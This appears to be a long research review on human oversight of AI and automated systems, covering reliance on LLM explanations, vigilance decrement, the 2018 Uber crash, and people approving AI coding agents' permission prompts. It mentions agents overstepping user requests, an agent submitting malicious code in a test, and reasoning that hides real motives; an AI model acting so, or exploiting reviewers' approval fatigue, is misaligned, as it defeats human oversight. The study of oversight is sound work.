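Trials from 2025 and 2026 allow a similar comparison for language models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants mostly couldn't solve the problems and had to judge the AI's answer by what came with it. Half the answers were wrong, and each group had 25 people. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used law-school questions and visual puzzles, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right on six out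 of ten items.

| Trial | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| | Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| | Links to sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9 | 23.1 |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Nothing | 60.4 | 45.8 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 42.0 |
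| | Full written reasoning | 75.0 | 46.0 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 53.1 |
| Cohen and colleagues, law-school questions | Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| | Language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 |
| | Probability of each option | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2 | 16.2 |
| | Probability of each option | 75.8 | 37.5 |

For the law-school questions and puzzles, a wrong answer counts as caught only if the participant also chose the right one.

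Explanations in favour of the answer led people to accept more right answers on the factual questions, the exam problems and the law-school questions. They also led people to catch many more wrong answers on the law-school questions, but fewer on the factual questions and slightly fewer on the exam problems. With a language model's explanation, participants got 72.5 percent of the law-school questions right, while the model itself got 60 percent.

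The law-school result is the best evidence here that explanations can help people spot errors, but the study needs to be replicated. The groups were small, and Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for caught errors as for overall accuracy, so one is probably a misprint. They also reused the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues, and people who read these caught somewhat more errors than people who read none. The larger study by Bansal and colleagues had found the opposite. The language model's explanations may have given readers more to check, since the experts' explanations were at most two sentences long.

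On the visual puzzles, people shown probabilities caught more than twice as many errors as people shown explanations. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some of it may also come from the kinds of mistakes the AI systems made, since the two groups saw answers from different systems.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the written reasoning accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. The paper concludes that written reasoning persuades people without informing them, but these results are more favorable than that. The improvement would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't help an overseer whose main job is to catch mistakes. Only the group given arguments for and against caught clearly more errors in the sample. That could be luck, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers,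 and gaps of seven percentage points are common by chance at that size.

Having something to compare with the answer seems to help people most. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, links to sources raised the catch rate by ten percentage points, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links and ignored them. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources language models cite. People also caught more wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (30.3 percent, compared with 16.7 percent when it didn't). In the question about Brazil, for example, the AI answered yes, but the population figures in its explanation came to roughly half. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, so the answers may also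 have differed in other ways.

An explanation can also stop people from looking further. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65.3 percent of participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6 percent when it gave an explanation. Cohen and colleagues saw something similar when they had 27 people solve puzzles in stages. Participants were right 37.0 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, but only the explanation made them more confident.

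Letting people question the model may not be enough either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who interacted with a language model judged its answers more accurately than the model did alone.

### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word goes back into the network as input, so the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the text shows none of the many calculations the network does for each word. Research described in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* (2026) found that the company's model Claude can put only a small set of its internal representations into words, while far more processing runs automatically.

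Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a model's reasoning matter. They took two models' reasoning about simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences a later one depended on. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

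In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably trace it instead to the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. The test is demanding, though. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next step differently, but it may simply have done the same calculation in another order. The models also solved every problem correctly, so the experiment can't show whether readers would have found a wrong step.

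Whether an explanation needs to give the network's real reasons depends on what the overseer is checking. To find out whether the software was right to refuse the decorator, the overseer can compare each stated reason with the file, even if the network didn't use those reasons. But an overseer who wants to know whether the software marks down foreign surnames needs to know what drove the decision, and a tidy argument about income would hide the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that AI agents' written reasoning can fail to reflect what drove their actions.

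Readers also miss mistakes in the text itself. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning about whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in most of the texts. Readers flagged 69.0 percent of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4 percent of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the error-free texts. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds that a reader would flag an error by about 40 percent, yet readers didn't report trusting the system more.

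Missing steps were also the most common error in AI models' unaltered reasoning. This is a problem for the benefits office, because an agent that opened the wrong tax record might write a page of sound reasoning and never mention whose record it was. A trained caseworker with a checklist might well notice the omission more often than Park's readers, who had no special training and each saw a single text.

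Overseers often don't get the full text of a model's intermediate steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that products such as ChatGPT tend to hide these steps, and Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries. A summary saves time, but the overseer has to trust that it includes any step that went wrong.

With agents, the full text can be too long to read. Mitchell and colleagues note that the relevant material includes the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose and its exchanges with other components, some of which change or disappear during the task. The researchers who studied failed runs stopped reading an agent's record at 200,000 characters, or roughly 33,000 words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take more than two hours for one task.

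### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have found that neurons can be more useful than the example of lipstick and wild boars suggests. Because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a network's activity as a larger set of cleaner signals. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in January that what a model does can be accounted for with as few ordinary neurons as autoencoder signals. They used this finding to build an automatic method for tracing which neurons influence an output. An engineer could use such a method to trace the decorator's refusal back to the neurons that mattered most for it.

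An overseer with 29 seconds for each claim can't yet make much use of tracing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's researchers needed a few hours to understand how the network processed a prompt only tens of words long. At three hours a claim, the benefits office would need 375 people to trace one day's 1,000 decisions, and real claims are much longer than those prompts. Automatic tracing should be much faster. But someone would still have to turn thousands of neuron values into a display that a caseworker can take in at a glance, and then test whether caseworkers catch more mistakes with it, which the apartment experiments show can't be assumed.

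Some mistakes can't be found by looking inside the network. If an agent opened the wrong person's tax record, a perfect trace of the network's computation would show that it read the income figure and applied the right rule, so a reviewer would have to check the name on the record to find the error.

Interpretability is more useful to people who have time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers study how a system behaves over many cases and then redesign or retrain it. An engineer might spend a week studying the internals of the benefits network, discover that it treats every large payment as income, and have it retrained. Or the engineer could add a warning that appears whenever a self-employed claimant has received a one-off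 payment. Like the message about the odd apartment, this warning would come from people who had studied the model beforehand, and the overseer could use it without understanding the network.

### Whether opacity matters so much

The researchers who named the control problem in 2019 doubt that opacity is as serious an obstacle as people assume, because humans also decide by processes that no one can inspect. A caseworker can't observe their own brain at work, and may think of their reasons only after deciding. Managers still supervise caseworkers by reading their reasons, comparing them with the file and tracking how many decisions are overturned on appeal.

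An overseer doesn't always need to see inside a neural network to check its work. Links to sources helped people catch a language model's wrong answers, even though the links revealed nothing about how the model had reached them. This is weaker support for treating a network like a colleague, because a network's mistakes are harder to predict and a manager therefore has less idea which files to check. A caseworker who wrongly counts materials payments as income also affects only their own claims, whereas a network with the same fault affects all 1,000 claims a day. It is therefore worth having an engineer spend a week looking inside the network, even if the overseer never does.

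## Attention: why people watching a reliable system miss its failures

An overseer who has enough time, knows the rules and can read the evidence may still miss a mistake. During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as the hours passed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem and work out how long a radar operator's shift should last.

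Mackworth built a test as dull as the job. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. They watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

Detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

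The half-hour break brought people back to their starting level. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and they immediately caught more skips. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption, like the break. The encouragement probably wasn't the reason for the improvement, because it made no difference when the experimenters told a different group to be on high alert whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a supposed danger zone.

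### Two ways to miss a signal

A person who reports fewer skips may have become worse at seeing them or less willing to report one when in doubt. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations. Suppose the benefits office overseer's impression of how suspicious each decision looks could be written as a score. Correct decisions score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, and the scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, here 2, is the overseer's sensitivity, written d′. The overseer objects to every decision that scores above some cut-off, called the criterion.

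A neutral criterion lies halfway between the averages, at 1. The table shows how the overseer's hits (wrong decisions caught) and false alarms (correct decisions reversed) vary under different conditions.

| Overseer's state | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2, neutral criterion | 84 | 16 |
| Sensitivity 2, criterion one unit stricter | 50 | 2 |
| Sensitivity down to 1, neutral criterion | 69 | 31 |
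| Sensitivity 2, neutral criterion, mind elsewhere 40 percent of the time | 50 | 10 |

A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity lowers hits but raises false alarms, so a researcher needs both figures to tell what has happened.

A stricter criterion can be sensible. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, the neutral overseer catches 17 of the errors but reverses 156 correct decisions, while the stricter overseer catches 10 and reverses 22 correct decisions. The office is better off with the stricter overseer unless a missed error does about 20 times as much harm as a wrong reversal. People may become stricter without planning to. They start a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation for much of the shift.

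Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity falls as well. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only that observers adopted a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman had concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 review of 42 studies found losses in a much wider range of tasks.

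Part of the trouble is that people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. In an easier task, with a sensitivity of 4, moving the criterion from 3.5 to 4 lowers hits from 69 to 50 percent, but in 500 ordinary events the researcher should expect about 0.1 false alarms before the change and 0.02 after it. The researcher will almost certainly count none both times and mistake the drop in hits for a loss of sensitivity. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) therefore recommends tasks that produce more false alarms.

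In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues tried this by having participants watch a stream of words and report any four-legged animal. Most of the other words were everyday objects, but for one group a few were animals without four legs, which people often reported by mistake. Sensitivity seemed to fall when measured across all the words, but when measured across only the animals, it stayed the same and the criterion became stricter. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, objected that this design was unsuitable for measuring sensitivity or the criterion.

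Lapses of attention can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity. Someone whose mind is elsewhere reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. The last overseer in the table sees as well as ever when paying attention, but the standard formula applied to those figures would give a sensitivity of about 1.3 instead of 2. Researchers can distinguish the two by varying signal strength, because people who are less sensitive still catch obvious signals, while people who aren't paying attention miss those too.

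*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults and found all three changes: a stricter criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with 356 people, who judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute against a flickering background. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The criterion became stricter and lapses increased, but they found decisive evidence that sensitivity did not fall. They also traced the earlier result to a fault in the statistical model.

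This is the best evidence so far, and *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with another task. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reported a large loss of sensitivity over 18 minutes, but it used the standard formula, which lapses can distort. Klein and Feltmate think sensitivity losses shouldn't be ruled out for every kind of monitoring task. The distinction matters for an overseer because a clearer display does little for someone who sees the fault but doesn't report it, or who isn't looking.

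### Rare faults

The pointer in Mackworth's test skipped 36 times an hour. A good automated system fails far less often, and rarity itself makes people miss things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Each image stayed on the screen until the person moved on, so people couldn't have missed the targets by blinking or glancing away at the wrong moment.

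Experts show the same effect. Breast-cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*). Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in daily practice and 12 percent in the session, according to the trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. They may also have tried harder in a special session, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

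People who search for several kinds of target seem to learn how rare each kind is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An overseer may similarly catch the software's usual mistakes but miss a kind it has made only once before. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) points out that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

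People who seldom find anything start to answer "nothing there" more quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses, and that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct an answer they had just given. A chance to correct answers would help an overseer who approves a payment and immediately realises it was a mistake, provided the payment hasn't already gone out.

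### Used up, elsewhere or shrunken

Psychologists have three main explanations for why attention fails when people keep watch and little happens. The oldest one still in wide use is that watching is hard work and gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. This fits the finding that people do worse when events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. When people in one experiment had to watch three displays at once, their detection began to fall from the first signal.

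But a depleted supply of attention should take time to refill, and one telephone call was enough to revive Mackworth's participants. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, describe a study that ended similarly. When the researchers told tired participants that the time left depended on how well they did, their accuracy returned to its early level, so they evidently still had attention to give. The 2026 finding that sensitivity holds steady also counts against this theory, because someone short of attention ought to become worse at telling signals from everything else.

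A second explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10 percent of the displays for one group and half for the other. A quarter of the searches were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People who searched for the rarer target were more often thinking about something else when it appeared, and people whose minds had wandered missed more targets. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the target's rarity added little to their predictions of misses.

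The researchers didn't rule out a separate effect of rarity, since some of the statistical models that included it did almost as well. Ten percent is also a fairly high rate for faults, and even a drowsy person can easily spot a T. On the other hand, being asked so often what they were thinking about may have kept people more attentive than usual. Other recent experiments support the same explanation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise studies in which people's thoughts strayed more as their performance fell, and greater interest in the task reduced both the straying and the decline.

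Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed a third explanation, that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it. Suppose that handling a sudden failure takes 70 units of attention and that a busy driver has 100. After half an hour in a car that drives itself, the driver's capacity may have shrunk to 50. The driver then can't handle the failure, but could have done so easily while driving by hand. This would explain why people sometimes do worst when they have too much or too little to do.

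To test the idea, Young and Stanton gave drivers a second task and divided the number of correct answers by the time spent looking at it. The less demanding the driving was, the fewer correct answers people gave per second of looking. A shrunken capacity should produce this result, but so would mind wandering, since a bored driver might look at the second task without working on it. Young and Stanton said the result was enough to justify further work.

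The theories overlap more than this list implies. Sharpe and Tyndall favour a compromise in which people keep their attention but gradually lose control over where it goes, so it drifts toward their own thoughts. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for all the results. The evidence is strongest for wandering minds and changing expectations, and weakest for the idea that attention runs out. However, the decline is not limited to people with wandering minds. Klein and Feltmate report that jumping spiders show a strikingly similar decline, and that caffeine reduces it.

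### Whether watching for rare faults is "humanly impossible"

Drawing on Mackworth's work, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic audible alarm has to do it.

In Mackworth's experiments, detection dropped by a tenth in the first half hour and then declined slowly, so after two hours people were worse at the task but still doing it. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, find the same pattern in most later work, with a steep early fall followed by a plateau or a slower decline.

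How much performance falls also depends on the task. Sharpe and Tyndall cite a study of lifeguards whose performance began to drop within five minutes in complex conditions. But in experiments from the 1960s, people watched 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout. People do better with sounds than with sights, and with signals that are stronger or last longer. Their performance holds steady when long practice has made detection automatic. In some studies of automation, people whose only task was to watch one system caught nearly all of its failures.

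Broadbent concluded in 1971 that catch rates do not decline over a session when the signal stays until someone notices it. Many real faults do stay, such as a wrong refusal letter in a file or an aircraft's steady loss of height. But an overseer who has to decide before the next case arrives can still miss a lasting fault, as the radiologists did. Catch rates may fall in the same way over a long session of approving an AI agent's actions.

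Bainbridge's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about what people can do, but her advice holds up better. Laboratory signals come every few minutes, whereas a reliable machine may run for months between failures. A two-hour experiment can't show how alert a person will be after six months without a failure, though the evidence on rare signals suggests they would do worse than in the laboratory. A designer who needs someone to notice a fault within seconds shouldn't count on an unaided person.

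### Taking over again

Besides noticing a fault, an overseer who is called back needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to come next. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a similar feel for the process. That feel rests on predictions and decisions they have already made, and it can't be read off a panel. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. With less time, the operator can sometimes gain more by making a heavily practised response first and thinking afterwards.

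Researchers can measure the delay in partly automated cars. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), put 26 drivers in a simulator that occasionally prompted them to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and they took longer if they had been reading. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7.

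*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared 129 studies and found that drivers took back control faster when the situation was more urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at another task, and when the car alerted them with a sound or a vibration. Drivers who had already been through one take-over in the experiment were also faster, so studies that repeat the exercise may overstate how ready people would be on an ordinary day.

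These times generally end when the driver touches the wheel or a pedal, but good driving can take longer to return. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after an automated stretch. A safety engineer who plans only for the average driver to grab the wheel in three seconds has not allowed for this slower recovery.

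### Tempe, 18 March 2018

In the first fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian, the person overseeing the car got almost no warning. Uber was testing a modified Volvo at night in Tempe, Arizona, with one person, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to watch the road and step in if needed. The car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

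The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicycle, switching back and forth. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she was crossing into the car's path. It detected the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, to stop the car from reacting to false alarms, so the warning sounded with only 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and she died.

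No driver could have used a warning of 0.2 seconds. Vasquez had to notice the danger without one, and the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. Vasquez had been looking down toward a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact. (Vasquez said that the show was only on to listen to.)

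The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision of its overseers among the contributing factors. A phone is a stronger distraction than a wandering mind, and Vasquez's glances may have had as much to do with trust in the car as with tired attention. But the previous autumn, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, leaving that person with a long, repetitive drive in a car that mostly drove itself. Uber had cameras pointing at its overseers but rarely looked at the recordings to check whether they were watching the road.

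Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

### Watching the driver

Millions of private drivers now have a milder version of Vasquez's job. A partially automated car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Carmakers have added monitoring systems to check that drivers do this. The simplest systems measure small forces on the steering wheel, which shows at most that a hand is on it. Newer ones point a camera at the driver's face and sound a warning if the driver looks away from the road for too long.

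In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road-safety regulator concluded that the cars' Autopilot system might not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems and found 11 poor and none good. European Union law requires newly approved models from July 2024, and all new cars from July 2026, to have a system that warns distracted drivers.

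Some cars go further and let drivers look away on certain roads until the car signals them to take over. The United Nations regulation for these systems normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after that signal before it begins to stop by itself. Most drivers in the take-over experiments would have had their hands on the wheel by then, but the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator would not, and few drivers would have steadied their steering. Drivers who are not ready in time depend on the car to stop safely without them.

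A camera can detect a driver looking at a phone, as Vasquez was, much more easily than a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else. In eye-tracking studies that Dewis and colleagues cite, people sometimes looked straight at a rare target and still failed to report it. Researchers are trying to detect such lapses from brain signals or from changes in how quickly people respond, but drivers give few responses to measure while the car is driving itself.

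## People approving the actions of AI coding agents

Programmers who supervise AI coding agents leave a much fuller record of their responses than drivers do. A coding agent writes and runs software on the programmer's computer. Before running a command that might do damage, it shows the programmer the command and waits for a response. The programmer can allow the command, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

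Anyone can answer a coding agent's permission prompt in a second, but answering it well may take much longer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains, so a programmer has to read the file to know what they are approving.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have approved many requests tend to stop looking closely at what they approve.

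### One dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic handed most of these decisions to an automated check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the check with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

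The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell as sessions went on, from about 17 percent for dangerous commands that came early to about 5 percent for those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed flat.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, but the rate alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that an automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99 percent of requests. The experiment is better evidence of reflexive approval because the correct response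 was always to refuse.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3 percent of them, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. By that rough measure, they had some ability to tell the two apart early on, but hardly any after 50 prompts.

The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command may have worried them less than it would have on their own computers, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more cautious. It is also unclear how much they knew about such commands. The article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*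 (Willison, 2026) calls them developers. And because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the 17 and 5 percent come from different people. Those who clicked fastest would have reached 50 prompts soonest, so part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far.

These problems make the exact figures doubtful, but they would have to be very large to close a gap between 14 and 89 percent. Human reviewers can do better on a project they care about. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how a human maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted to a public software project during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. However, the institute adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

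### What the person added to the check

Since the testers and the check judged the same commands, it is possible to work out what a company would gain by using both.

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, and people stopped 6 of them. The check and the people together would have stopped 943, which raises the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If human and machine errors had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116 (13.6 percent). They stopped 5 percent of what the check missed and 15 percent of what it caught. Six cases are few, but the commands the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise, and a second reviewer helps much less when both tend to miss the same things.

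The total of 943 applies only if either the person or the check can stop a command. If the check could only refer suspicious commands to a person for a final decision, and people answered as the testers did, the arrangement would stop only the 137 commands that both refused. People might well be more careful with a command they knew the software had flagged, but an experiment with a similar arrangement found no sign of this.

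In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these seven. In another group, a model approved eight actions and left ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped. That group blocked 53.9 percent of the seven, so having fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. A third group set rules in advance for types of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask me", and then blocked even fewer of the seven, about 40 percent.

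### Why people said yes

The decline during Anthropic's sessions looks like the vigilance decrement, but growing trust would produce the same curve, because each harmless prompt gives the overseer a little more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The experiment can't separate the two effects, and both probably occur. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One called reading every request exhausting. Another noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". A third described deciding to read nothing because they had three hours to deliver something, a reason separate from tiredness or trust.

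Testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in the session, too soon for tiredness or trust built up along the way to explain the approvals. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or they may not have understood what they were reading.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an idea of how much it matters that people understand what they are approving. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine, but the agent had filled that file with raw invoice data several steps earlier. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, which saw different amounts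 of information.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

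Half of the requests were unsafe and each person judged only 12, so rarity and fatigue can't explain much of the error. People who saw only the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests because the prompt left out what they needed to know. This is a capacity problem, and better prompts reduced it considerably. The extra benefit from stating the consequence is less certain, because the third and fourth groups had the same facts and the difference between them could be chance.

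The participants in Yan's study also did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably for similar reasons. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions overstepped, and participants had at most 18 decisions to make. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people who had to allow or deny every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but a traveller might welcome.

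Uninformative prompts also cause harm outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. If each prompt took the 33 seconds that people spent when the consequence was stated, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours.

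Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers approved the commands, though, if the commands were as clearly dangerous as the company says. A programmer who read such a command would presumably have recognised the danger, so many of the testers probably didn't read it. To find out, researchers would need to record how long each tester looked at the prompt and ask them afterwards what they thought was in it.

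People are much stricter about plans. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time, according to Anthropic. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and the user knows better than anyone whether that is what they wanted. The same person may therefore check one kind of question carefully and approve another with little scrutiny. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

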